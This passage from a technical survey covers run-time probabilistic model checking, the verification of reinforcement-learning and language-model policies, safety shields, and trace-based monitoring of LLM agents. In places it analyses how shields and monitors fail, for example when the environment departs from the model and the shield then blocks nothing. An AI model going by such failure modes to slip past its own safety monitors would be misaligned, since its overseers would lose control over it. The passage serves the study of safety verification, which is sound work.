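Suppose monitoring shows that $x$ has risen to 0.05. Analysis gives $P_1 \approx 0.0060$, so the requirement no longer holds. If another company offers an alarm service that fails in 3% of calls, the system calculates during planning that this service would lower $P_1$ to about 0.0036, and switches to it during execution.

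The loop can also act before the failure covered by the requirement occurs. Patients can request alarms themselves, without an analysis, and those alarms use the same service. If several of them fail, the estimate of $x$ rises and the model predicts a violation of the requirement about analyses, even if every alarm after an analysis has so far succeeded. A monitor that only checks the trace against that requirement would find no violation.

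### Estimating the failure rate

The system never observes $x$ itself, only individual alarms that succeed or fail. Rafiq (2015), in *Online Markov Chain Learning for Quality of Service Engineering*, sets out the Bayesian rule that earlier work in this field used to turn those observations into an estimate. Let $x_0$ be the designer's initial estimate, and suppose $f$ of the first $k$ alarms fail. The new estimate is

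$$x_k = \frac{c}{c+k}\,x_0 + \frac{k}{c+k}\cdot\frac{f}{k} = \frac{c\,x_0 + f}{c+k}.$$

The number $c$ expresses confidence in the initial estimate. It has the same effect as $c$ earlier alarms that failed at the rate $x_0$.

The choice of $c$ matters in the medical example because the system starts close to its limit. With $c = 50$, if the first alarm fails, the estimate rises from 0.04 to $3/51 \approx 0.059$ and the model checker reports a violation. With $c = 1{,}000$, the estimate rises only to 0.041 and the requirement still holds. A small $c$ makes the system change services after chance failures, while a large one delays its response to a real problem.

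If a service's failure rate never changes, enough data will eventually solve this. But the gap between 0.04 and 0.0417 equals two standard errors of the observed rate only after about 51,000 alarms, and a medical service for a few hundred patients might never send that many.

### Why the explosion returns under a time limit

To check a reachability property of a Markov chain, a model checker solves a system of equations with one unknown per state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. The check can run overnight before the system is released, but once the system is in service, the check has to finish while the answer is still useful, perhaps on the small processor of a battery-powered sensor.

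Planning multiplies the work because the system may have to check every configuration it could adopt. An application that uses ten services, each available from five suppliers, has $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, configurations. At one second per check, checking them all would take 113 days.

Calinescu and colleagues used PRISM in projects on power management, data-centre resources and service selection. They report acceptable overheads for small and medium-sized systems and say that larger ones need faster algorithms.

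### Formulas computed in advance

The medical example suggests one such algorithm. Once someone has derived $P_1 = (1-y) \times 0.12 \times x$, the system can update the result with two multiplications and a subtraction, without running a model checker. *Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli, 2011) argued that systems in service could not use standard tools unchanged. Their later paper, *Supporting Self-adaptation via Quantitative Verification and Sensitivity Analysis at Run Time* (Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi), gives a full method, with a tool called WM, for deriving formulas before release.

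Let $Q$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between states in which the system is still working on a request, and let $b$ list the probabilities of moving from each of those states directly to failure. The probabilities $p$ of ending in failure satisfy $p = Qp + b$, so

$$p = (I-Q)^{-1}\,b.$$

An ordinary model checker solves this with numbers. WM leaves the changeable probabilities as symbols and produces a formula.

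Loops in the model turn the formula into a fraction. For example, suppose that after each failed alarm the system tries again with probability $r$ and otherwise gives up. The probability $q$ that it finally gives up satisfies $q = x(1-r) + xrq$, so

$$q = \frac{x(1-r)}{1-xr}.$$

With $x = 0.04$ and $r = 0.5$, this is about 0.020, half the original failure rate. Real models have many overlapping loops, which can make the formulas very long.

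Filieri and colleagues compared WM's formulas with PRISM and another checker, MRMC, on 128 random Markov chains with 50 to 500 states and about 40 changeable probabilities each. The two checkers' running times grew quickly with model size. Evaluating the formulas took nearly the same time at every size and was orders of magnitude faster.

The formula also shows which assumption matters most. In the medical example, a small rise in $x$ raises $P_1$ by 0.12 times as much, while a small rise in $y$ lowers it by 0.0048 times as much. The system should therefore look for a better alarm service. A worse analysis service makes the requirement easier to satisfy, because an analysis that fails can't lead to a failed alarm. A planner that checked only this requirement would have a reason to choose the worse analysis service, so it also needs the limit on all service failures.

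The slow part of the computation still has to be done, but at design time. One version of the method takes time exponential in the number of states with changeable transitions. On random models with up to 30 such states, it finished in under six minutes but nearly filled 8 gigabytes of memory. Another version, which eliminates equations one at a time, took less than five minutes on models with 100 states and up to 45 changeable probabilities. If a requirement contains one probabilistic condition inside another, the formula can become too large for a small device to store.

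The method also depends on knowing in advance which numbers will change. A formula for $P_1$ in terms of $x$ and $y$ doesn't account for a new service that the software starts to call between the analysis and the alarm. The new service changes the structure of the model, so someone has to derive the formula again.

### Reusing the previous result

Incremental methods keep the model and repeat only the part of the check that a change affects, as Sokolsky and Smolka did for models without probabilities. In 2011, Marta Kwiatkowska, David Parker and Hongyang Qu published an incremental method for Markov decision processes, which contain choices of action as well as probabilities. It divides the model into groups of states that can all reach one another, solves the groups in order, and reuses the results for groups that the change cannot affect. It handles changed probabilities but not new transitions.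 Calinescu and colleagues report reductions of up to two orders of magnitude with this method.

In *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues allow some changes to the model's structure. One of their examples is Zeroconf, a protocol that lets a device joining a network choose its own address. The device broadcasts $K$ messages to check whether another device already uses the address, and takes it if it gets no reply. In the model, a rule lets the device send another message while it has sent fewer than $K$.

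If $K$ changes from 10 to 11, that rule gives the same result in every state where the device has sent at most nine messages. The method finds the states where the result differs, explores onward from them, and removes states the device can no longer reach. It then solves the new model, starting from the best actions in the old one instead of arbitrary ones.

The times below are totals, in seconds, for a series of models in which one parameter varies.

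| Benchmark | Building from scratch | Building with reuse | Solving from scratch | Solving with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf, 3.0 to 5.8 million states | 854 | 314 | 9,334 | 4,218 |
| mer, 8,000 to 592,000 states | 430 | 44 | 71 | 66 |
| firewire, about 1.6 million states | 266 | 42 | 174 | 182 |

Building the model became up to ten times faster, but solving it became at most about twice as fast and sometimes slightly slower. Solving takes most of the time for the large Zeroconf models, one for each $K$ from 10 to 20. Their total time fell from about 10,200 seconds to 4,500, which is still nearly seven minutes per check. A data centre could wait that long when deciding whether to order more servers, but it is too slow for a device joining a network.

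The changes must also be small. Forejt and colleagues vary parameters within a fixed set of components, so their method does not cover an unknown agent that joins with its own program. For the changes it does cover, the result is as exact as that of a full check, unlike the results of the faster methods below.

### Sampling runs instead of searching states

Statistical model checking simulates the model many times and counts how often the property holds, without ever building the whole state graph. The number of simulations depends on how accurate the answer must be, not on how many states the model has, though each simulation of a larger model may take longer.

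In *ActivFORMS*, Weyns and Iftikhar (2018) use this method because, they argue, exhaustive checking at run time suffers from state explosion. Their approach also verifies the feedback loop, which earlier work had largely taken for granted. Before release, a conventional model checker tests models of the loop's monitoring, analysis, planning and execution stages. A virtual machine then runs the same models directly, which avoids the errors a programmer might introduce by translating them into code. Operators can also add new goals and update the loop while the system runs. Weyns and Iftikhar tested the approach on a network of security sensors in buildings in Leuven.

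Statistical checking returns an interval and a level of confidence. A standard bound, the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, gives a number of simulations that always suffices to estimate a probability to within $\pm\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\alpha$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

For an accuracy of one percentage point at 95% confidence, that is about 18,400 simulations. Many systems could manage this between decisions.

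The medical example is much harder because the estimate must be accurate to 0.0002 to tell 0.0048 from the limit of 0.005, and the bound then requires 46 million simulations. Uppaal-SMC, the tool behind ActivFORMS, stops as soon as its interval is narrow enough. For a probability this small, a normal approximation suggests about 460,000 simulations would be enough. That is still far more computation than the formula needs, since it gives the number in three operations. Sampling works best when the model is huge and the system meets its limits by a wide margin.

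Besides giving inexact results, a simulation has to pick one option whenever the model leaves a choice open. Uppaal-SMC picks at random, with each option equally likely by default. A check that would conventionally cover everything the other agents could do therefore covers only what happens on average if they act at random. This may be a fair description of harmless variation in timing, but a competitor that deliberately picks the worst moment to act could cause failures far more often than the simulations predict.

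### Letting a learner choose what to check

Sampling reduces the computation needed for each check but not the number of configurations to check. *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning in the Decision-Making* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021) studies a system that uses linear regression to predict a quality of each configuration, such as the share of data packets a sensor network would lose. The system discards configurations with poor predicted values and runs statistical model checking on the rest.

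The danger is that the regression discards the best configuration. The model checker then gives an accurate verdict on a worse one, and nothing in that verdict reveals the mistake. Gheibi and colleagues calculate an expected error of

$$\sqrt{r} + \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the error of statistical checking and $r$ is the learner's expected squared error on new cases. Nobody can measure $r$ directly, but learning theory bounds how far it can lie from the average squared error on the training examples. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the difference is at most

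$$\delta = (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{d\,\big(\ln(2m/d)+1\big) - \ln(\eta/4)}{m}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples, $a$ and $b$ are the smallest and largest possible squared errors, and $d$ is a measure of the learner's flexibility, which for linear regression equals the number of inputs plus one. The full result adds a term because the training examples come from statistical checking.

The bound is sound but very loose. For a regression with ten inputs and 1,000 training examples that predicts a packet loss between 0 and 1, $\delta$ is about 0.27 when $\eta = 0.05$. Even if the regression fits its training examples perfectly, the theorem guarantees only that $\sqrt{r}$ is below about 0.52, or 52 percentage points of packet loss. With 100,000 examples, the figure is still 19 points. The regression may do far better in practice, but the evidence for that comes from testing, not from the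 theorem.

The theorem also assumes that training examples and later cases come independently from one fixed distribution. Self-adaptive systems are built for changing environments, so this assumption is most likely to fail when the system has to adapt.

Cámara, Muccini and Vaidhyanathan's *Quantitative Verification-Aided Machine Learning* uses a reinforcement learner, which learns by trial and reward, to propose a single configuration. PRISM then checks only that configuration. If the model predicts that it will break a limit on energy or data traffic, the learner receives a penalty and has to propose again.

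They simulated 24 hours of a science street fair in L'Aquila, where battery-powered sensors count visitors and cars. The system could arrange its sensors and controllers in three patterns and re-evaluated the choice every minute. The utility score in the table rewards savings and penalises violations.

| Method | Energy used (joules) | Energy violations | Traffic violations | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
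| Learning and checking | 851 | 2 | 23 | 355 |
| Learning alone | 1,051 | 8 | 25 | 273 |
| Checking alone | 1,246 | 25 | 29 | 218 |

The combination of learning and checking scored about 63% higher than checking alone. Cámara and colleagues report a 39% advantage over learning alone, but their published scores work out to 30%. A decision took about two seconds on average, including about one second for each check. PRISM occasionally rejected six proposals in a row, and the learner must have repeated some of them because it had only three patterns to choose from.

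We can learn little about state explosion from these results, because three patterns are few enough to check every time. We can learn more about how accurate models are. "Checking alone" examined every pattern and chose the one with the best predicted result, yet it did worst. Its predictions must often have been poor, and it had no way to learn from them. The learner did better by using feedback from the results of earlier decisions. Even so, configurations that had passed the check led to 25 violations.

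### When the learned probabilities are wrong

Calinescu and colleagues write that run-time verification provides "irrefutable proof" that a reconfiguration is correct, but a model checker proves properties of a model, so the proof applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate.

Old data can give a model the wrong probabilities. Suppose the medical system has sent 10,000 alarms, of which 4% failed, and the failure rate then rises to 5%. With the Bayesian rule above and $c = 50$, the system has to send about 2,100 more alarms before the estimate passes 0.0417. This delay would be longer if the service had a longer record of working well.

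Rafiq measured this delay in simulations of a bioinformatics program that uses 18 web services and must finish successfully with probability at least 0.95. According to PRISM's calculation, one of the services must succeed in at least 99.1% of calls to meet this requirement. In the simulations, that service received about one call per second, and its success rate fell from 99.2% to 99.0% and later recovered. Rafiq compared the plain rule with one that gives an observation of age $t$ seconds a weight of $1.001^{-t}$, which halves about every 12 minutes.

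| Pattern of change | Delay before detection, plain rule | Delay, weighted rule | False alarm after recovery, plain rule | False alarm, weighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long good period, then a drop | 12,990 s | 680 s | 3,130 s | 700 s |
| Long drop | 8,694 s | 699 s | 2,890 s | 1,050 s |
| Short drop | never detected | 840 s | none | 430 s |

With the plain rule, the system would have violated its requirement for up to three and a half hours while the model checker reported that the requirement was met. The weighted rule cut that time to between 11 and 14 minutes.

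Rafiq averaged 100 simulations, so the results from a single system would probably be noisier. Weights that fade this quickly leave the equivalent of about 2,000 equally weighted observations, which gives the estimated success rate a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The service was never more than 0.1 percentage points from its limit, so in any one run the estimate would often cross the limit by chance and trigger a needless reconfiguration. Faster fading makes this worse, and with a weight of $1.01^{-t}$ Rafiq's estimates swung visibly up and down. Rafiq also developed a version that adjusts the fading to the frequency of observations, but adjusting the fading can't add information missing from the observations.

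An error in a model's structure is harder to detect than an outdated parameter value. The medical model uses one failure rate for all alarms, so it can predict failures after an analysis from failures of alarms that patients request. Suppose requested alarms fail in 3% of cases and alarms after an analysis in 5%, perhaps because the analysis has already overloaded the network. If the two kinds of alarm are equally common, the system estimates $x = 0.04$ and reports that the requirement holds. The true probability is 0.0060, and more data of the same kind will only increase the system's confidence in the wrong answer.

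When the system switches to a service it hasn't used, it has no observations of that service and must rely on the supplier's figure or a designer's guess. It also stops collecting data on the service it left, so it may not detect when that service recovers. Occasional test calls to unused services would help, but they would add overhead.

A reconfiguration based on a wrong model can do more harm than the supposed fault. Rushby gives the example of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, in May 1997. Its display software received a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second, treated it as implausible and reset, which blanked the instruments. The roll was real, and the pilots were trying to recover from it. Rushby proposes calculating responses to suspected faults from a model of the whole system, so that a step that seems reasonable for one component doesn't endanger the rest. The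 model's designers would still have to include the possibility of an aircraft rolling that fast.

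## Checking trained policies and shielding agents that are still learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. It learns a policy, a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. The policy is often a neural network.

A network with a million 32-bit weights has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so no checker can search all the policies it might learn. Researchers have avoided this search either by freezing the policy after training and checking only that one, or by leaving the policy out of the model and proving that a limit on the agent's actions keeps it safe whatever it learns.

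### Checking a frozen policy

A fixed policy makes all the choices in a Markov decision process, which leaves an ordinary Markov chain. To build this chain, the checker can query the policy in the start state, add the states that the chosen action can lead to, and repeat this for each new state. It therefore builds only the states that the policy can reach.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give an example with four positions. From A, the action UP leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8. DOWN leads to C with probability 0.4 and to D with probability 0.6. Suppose that D is a collision and that the run ends after one move. If the policy always chooses UP, the checker builds only A, B and C, and the probability of a collision is zero. If the policy chooses UP with probability 0.3 and DOWN with probability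 0.7, the chain has these transitions:

$$P(B) = 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06, \qquad P(C) = 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.52, \qquad P(D) = 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42.$$

This policy reaches all four states, so the chain has as many states as the full process. It has fewer transitions, because the two ways of getting to C merge into one.

Without a policy, a checker can only compute the worst case over all policies, which is a collision probability of 0.6. That bound would hold after any further learning, but such bounds are often too pessimistic to be useful.

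Gross and Spieker tested the method on three games. In Freeway a chicken crosses a busy road, in Crazy Climber a climber avoids falling objects, and in Avoidance an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid. They compared the trained policy both with a simplified version that always takes the most probable action and with the whole process.

| Game and event | What they checked | States | Transitions | Probability | Time |
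|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, reaches the goal | Most probable action only | 123 | 340 | 0.7 | 2.5 s |
| | Trained policy | 496 | 2,000 | 0.7 | 11 s |
| | Whole process | 496 | 2,800 | 1.0 | 0.06 s |
| Crazy Climber, ever collides | Most probable action only | 8,192 | 32,768 | 0.0 | 146 s |
| | Trained policy | 40,960 | 270,336 | 1.0 | 1,313 s |
| | Whole process | 40,960 | 385,024 | 1.0 | 0.4 s |
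| Avoidance, collides within 100 steps | Most probable action only | 625 | 8,698 | 0.84 | 1.5 s |
| | Trained policy | 15,625 | 892,165 | 0.84 | 1,325 s |
| | Whole process | 15,625 | 1,529,185 | 1.0 | 2.0 s |

Always taking the most probable action cuts the number of states to between 4% and 25% of the total. The trained policies reached every state, probably because a trained network seldom gives an action a probability of exactly zero. (The paper's text describes the whole process as having more states, but the counts it reports are equal.) Checking the policy in Crazy Climber took about 3,000 times as long as checking the whole process. Almost all of that time went into building the chain, which requires querying the network in every state.

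This method therefore doesn't relieve state explosion for policies that choose at random. Its advantage is that it checks the actual policy. In Crazy Climber, the simplified version never collides, while the trained policy is certain to, because even an unlikely mistake will eventually happen in an endless game. Checking only the simplified version would miss those collisions.

### Language models as policies

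The checker only needs to know which action the policy chooses in each state, so the policy can be any program that chooses actions. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses small open language models as policies. For each state, the tool writes a prompt describing the task and the situation, and reads an action from the model's reply. A fixed random seed makes the same prompt always get the same reply.

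In one task, the agent crosses a frozen lake of 4 × 4 squares with four holes. A move goes in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. A policy trained by reinforcement learning fell into a hole with probability 0.18. Four of the five language models fell in with probability 0.96 or more, and the fifth, Mistral 7B, with probability exactly zero.

The state count explains this perfect score. Mistral's chain has only four states, and the goal is six moves from the start, so the agent can never reach it. The chain would have these four states and ten transitions if the model answered "UP" every time and the agent slid back and forth along the top edge.

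These models were small even for 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The running times are more useful for judging the method. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, reached 691 states in a stock-trading task, and the check took 678 seconds. DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Checking it on the 17 states of the frozen lake took more than four hours, or about 15 minutes per state, and the check on the trading task did not finish within the five-hour limit.

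The method also requires a memoryless policy, one that depends only on the current state. If an agent remembers its conversation, the conversation is part of its state, and the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length.

### Sampling the runs of a frozen policy

When a policy reaches too many states for a checker to build them all, the checker can simulate the policy's runs instead. Timo Gros, Michaela Klauck and colleagues introduced this method as deep statistical model checking in 2020, and *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* (Klauck, 2022) develops it further. The method works like the statistical checking described earlier, except that the trained network makes each choice the model leaves open. The simulator therefore doesn't have to choose at random, and the result describes the trained agent's behaviour.

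Their test problem was Racetrack, in which a car on a grid must reach the finish without hitting a wall. The car has a position and a velocity, and the network chooses among nine ways to change the velocity. With probability 0.2, the change has no effect because the road is too slippery. The researchers estimated the probability of success or of a crash from every square of the map, to within one percentage point at 95% confidence.

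The resulting maps showed where a network was unsafe. On the smallest track, crash probabilities were mostly below 0.1, while on two larger ones they exceeded 0.5 over large areas. One network, trained on a ring-shaped track only from the starting line, happened to find the lower route first and learned nothing useful about the upper half. Its training curve did not show this gap.

State explosion hardly changed the number of simulations per starting square, even as the researchers refined the grid and the process grew to nearly 150 million states. The time per square grew about linearly with the size of the map because the runs became longer. Covering all the squares still took a lot of computing time, and the whole scaling study used about 158,000 processor hours.

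*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that the method treats the network as a black box but needs a formal, executable model of the task. As with other statistical checking, an accuracy of one percentage point is too coarse to estimate the probability of rare accidents.

### Why an update voids the result

Both kinds of check cover only the version of the policy that was checked. Suppose the policy in the four-position example always chose UP when the engineers checked it, and one more round of training makes it choose DOWN. It then collides with probability 0.6, in a state the checker never built.

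Gordon's agents could sometimes re-check only the part of a plan that had changed. But a training step on a neural network can change the action in any state, so there is no small part to re-check on its own.

An update that raises the average reward can still make the policy worse in some states. On one Racetrack map, the average reward increased slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 rounds of training, but over the same period the probability of reaching the finish from an area near the start fell below 0.25. Results from checking the earlier network would therefore have been misleading about the later one.

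### Deriving a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to protect an agent while it is still learning. A shield blocks unsafe actions before they take effect. An algorithm computes the shield in advance from a safety property and a model of the environment. It does this by solving a game in which the agent chooses an action and the environment responds in any way the model allows. The agent wins if it never reaches a forbidden state.

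One of their examples is a water tank whose controller learns to save energy. In a smaller version that shows how the algorithm works, the level must stay between 1 and 6 litres. Each second, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres if the valve is open, and falls by 0 or 1 if it is closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep a new position for two seconds.

A state consists of the level and the condition of the valve, which is open, closed, just opened or just closed. In the last two conditions it can't move yet. Six levels and four conditions make 24 states. The algorithm repeatedly removes states in which every available action might lead to a forbidden or removed state:

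1. At 5 or 6 litres with the valve just opened, the valve has to stay open and the tank may overflow. At 1 litre with the valve just closed, it has to stay closed and the tank may run dry. The algorithm removes these three states.
2. In each of the other 21 states, the agent still has an action that can't lead to a removed state. Nothing more goes, and the algorithm stops.

These 21 states are the winning region $W$. The shield allows an action $a$ in state $s$ only if every possible outcome is in $W$:

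$$\text{Allowed}(s) = \{\,a : \text{every outcome of } a \text{ in } s \text{ lies in } W\,\}.$$

| Level | If the valve is closed and free to move | If the valve is open and free to move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | must open | must stay open |
| 2 | either | must stay open |
| 3–4 | must stay closed | either |
| 5–6 | must stay closed | must close |

The shield blocks opening the valve at 3 litres because the valve would then have to stay open for two seconds, and the level might reach 7. A monitor that checked only one step ahead would allow it, since the level could rise to at most 5 in the first second.

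An agent that starts in $W$ stays safe because every state in $W$ has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action keeps the agent in $W$ whatever the environment does. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more actions than necessary, given its model.

This calculation doesn't depend on the learner. The controller might be a table or a network with a billion weights, and it might change after every action, but the game still has 24 states because it already includes every sequence of allowed actions. Further learning only changes which of these sequences the agent follows. For the original tank, with 100 litres and a three-second delay, the game has 602 states. The resulting shield blocks opening above 93 litres and took less than a second to compute.

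A shield can give the learner a list of allowed actions or replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. Replacement works even with an agent that has finished training and was never designed for a shield. But an agent that trains with replacements may never learn to avoid the unsafe actions itself, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

In one experiment, a neural network learned to steer a simulated car around a block. The shield took two seconds to compute and intervened near the walls. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

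### Monitors derived from proofs

The game requires a finite number of states, but a real vehicle's position and speed vary continuously. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) therefore derive the set of safe actions from a mathematical proof about the physics.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain the idea with a train that must stop before point $e$. The train is at position $x$ with speed $v$. It can accelerate at rate $A$ or brake at rate $B$, and the controller makes a new choice at least every $T$ seconds. The theorem has the form

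$$\text{Init} \rightarrow [(\text{Ctrl};\,\text{Plant})^*]\,\text{Safe},$$

which means that if the train starts in a suitable state, it stays safe however many times the controller acts and the train then moves. Braking is always allowed. Accelerating is allowed only if

$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e.$$

The second and third terms are the distance the train covers while accelerating for $T$ seconds, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 metres per second, with $A = B = 1$ and $T = 1$, the train may accelerate only if it has at least 20 + 0.5 + 220.5 = 241 metres left.

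A person proves the theorem once, using a proof assistant. The formula then covers infinitely many positions and speeds, and the monitor evaluates it in a few arithmetic steps. The learner can choose any action that passes, for instance to save energy or make the ride smoother.

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes two monitors in Fulton and Platzer's method. A controller monitor checks each action against conditions like the one above. A model monitor checks whether the system behaves as the model predicts. If it doesn't, the agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn how to return to a situation the model covers.

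Fulton and Platzer tested this on a simple model of adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to the car ahead. They report that the learner kept the performance benefits of reinforcement learning. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) adds that feedback from the monitors during training makes learning considerably faster.

### When the environment model is wrong

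The proof of safety holds only if the environment behaves as the model allows. In the small tank, the shield lets the agent open the valve at 2 litres. If the water pressure is higher than assumed and the level rises by 3 litres a second, the water reaches 5 litres, then 8, and the tank overflows even though the shield is running.

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield gives no protection once the environment departs from the model. The shield only has to work in environments that match the model, so its construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent. After such a win, every action counts as safe and the shield blocks nothing. Fulton and Platzer's model monitor does detect the mismatch, but their safety proof no longer applies while the agent is learning to return to situations the model covers.

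Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable whenever the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment. A cautious model can be much rougher than a full simulation. For example, the model of the tank has to include the limits on the flow, but not how much energy the heater uses at each level.

### When the shield's own states explode

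Each state of the game combines a state of the property with a state of the environment model, so the game can still grow exponentially if the environment model does. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a robot shared a 15 × 9 grid with one moving opponent, and computing the shield took 0.6 seconds. If the robot and five opponents could each be on any of the 135 squares, there would be $135^6 \approx 6 \times 10^{12}$ combinations. Visiting them all at a million a second would take about 70 days.

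The model used to build a shield can leave out everything that doesn't matter for safety, which often helps a great deal, but it has to include all five opponents if the robot could collide with any of them. A proof doesn't require listing the states, but someone has to find it, and Feng and colleagues note that proof assistants leave part of this work to the user.

### Safe agents that never succeed

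A shield enforces properties of the form "nothing bad happens", including some with deadlines, but it can't make the agent succeed at its task. A car can avoid crashing by staying parked, so the Racetrack researchers measured how often it reached the finish as well as how often it crashed.

On the frozen lake, a shield would make success impossible, because the game treats every slip as something the environment may choose. From the start, the only way to be certain of never falling in is to choose "UP" forever and slide along the top edge, so the shield would allow nothing else. The agent would behave exactly as Mistral did. The shield would block the policy from reinforcement learning, which falls in with probability 0.18. Probabilistic shields block an action only when its risk exceeds a limit, but the designer has to set that limit.

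Shields can also affect what the agent learns. On the 15 × 9 grid, only one of the shielded learners found the best route. It ranked three actions at each step so that the shield could pick the first safe one, and it received no penalty when the shield overruled it. The others, which submitted a single action or received penalties, learned worse routes.

### Improving the model while the agent works

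A designer who is unsure about the environment has to assume the worst, so the shield blocks many harmless actions. Preparing a separate shield for each possible environment would multiply the computation. For settings where several models of the environment might apply, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) dealt with this by updating the model in ways that preserve the safety proof.

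Feng and colleagues instead prove one theorem that contains the unknown quantities as symbols. In their train example, a commanded acceleration $u$ produces an actual acceleration of $\theta u + \varphi$, and nobody knows $\theta$ or $\varphi$ exactly. The shield uses a lower bound $\underline{\theta}$ and an upper bound $\bar{\varphi}$, so it can rely on a braking rate of

$$\underline{\theta}B - \bar{\varphi}.$$

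Suppose $B = 1$ and the train starts with $\underline{\theta} = 0.8$ and $\bar{\varphi} = 0.1$. The guaranteed braking rate is 0.7, and stopping from 20 metres per second takes up to 286 metres. If measurements later tighten the bounds to 0.95 and 0.02, the maximum stopping distance falls to 215 metres, and the shield lets the train accelerate in places where it previously had to brake. The proof does not need to be repeated, because it covers every value of the bounds. The measurements are noisy, so the guarantee now holds with high probability instead of certainty.

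The designer still has to get the form of the equation right. In this example $\theta$ is a constant, and the shield always keeps the tightest bound it has found. If rain weakened the brakes after a dry morning, the shield would keep using the morning's bound. The framework can also handle unknowns that vary, such as the slope of the track at each position, but only if the designer lists them and specifies a limit on how fast they can change.

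In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes that the agent should learn the model as well. Delgrange considers verifying only after training too brittle for agents that must keep adapting, and says that most methods for verifying during training need an accurate model in advance or don't scale. The agent would learn a world model, a compact model that predicts how its surroundings respond to its actions, and a model checker would repeatedly check the policy against this model. The agent would also estimate how far the world model departs from reality, and accept a new policy only if the estimated safety margin is large enough.

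One version of this test keeps every model consistent with the data so far and accepts an update only if it is an improvement under all of them. For a completely new situation, a language model would write a candidate world model in the input language of a model checker such as PRISM. The checker would return any errors, and the language model would revise its draft.

This would address both the unknown environment and the size of the search, since the checker works on a compact model instead of the full environment. The hard part becomes estimating the model's error. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot in a warehouse finds a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe, because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier is supposed to mark the route as uncertified. Existing error estimates often assume that the data come from a fixed distribution or that the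 agent has already explored everywhere, and neither is true of a robot about to enter a new corridor.

Delgrange's paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. It acknowledges that generated models may be inconsistent, that errors may build up over repeated revisions, and that verification may become the bottleneck. The robot also can't certify the shortcut without data from it, so someone has to collect that data before the route has been proved safe.

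## Language-model agents: models learned from their own runs

The checks of language models in the previous section worked because somebody had already written down the process. The rules of the frozen lake specify the squares and the probability of each slip. An agent that repairs software or handles customers' orders has no such description. It is a language model running in a loop with tools, which are functions it can call to search files, run tests or change a database. The model reads the conversation so far and writes text. The surrounding program carries out any tool call in that text and adds the result to the conversation.

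The agent's next step can depend on anything in the conversation, so a complete state has to include all of it. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible conversations of only 1,000 tokens. The state also includes the files and databases that the tools can change, and any notes the agent keeps between tasks. Changes may also come from outside the agent, as when a website changes its layout or the supplier replaces the language model with a new version.

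Some agents come with a small model, a graph that determines which component can run after which. Programmers often build these agents in frameworks such as LangGraph. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety rules for language-model agents. One of the tools it covers, AgentProof, extracts the graph and checks it before release, taking less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of 18 workflows it checked, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a policy about human approval.

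Checkers like this need a fixed workflow, but most agents in realistic use plan as they go. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, whereas repairing real software may take hundreds. With 20 tools, there are 3.2 million sequences of 5 calls and about $10^{39}$ sequences of 30, before counting the different arguments each call can take.

### Counting what the agent does

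The alternative is to let the agent run and build a model from its traces. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, describes a program that does this in four steps:

1. Whenever the agent uses a tool, the program records the state before, the tool and the state after.
2. It adds this transition to its counts and updates a Markov decision process, in which the actions are the tools and the probabilities describe their results.
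3. The model checker Storm computes the quantities that the developer listed in a configuration file, such as the probability of success.
4. The program displays the results, and can raise an alert or trigger a response if one of them crosses a limit.

If $C(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has used tool $a$ in state $s$, and $C(s,a,s')$ is the number of those uses that led to state $s'$, the estimated probability is

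$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{C(s,a,s')}{C(s,a)}.$$

The medical-assistance system described earlier also updated the probabilities in its model from data, but engineers had designed the model's structure by hand. Here the transitions come from the data too.

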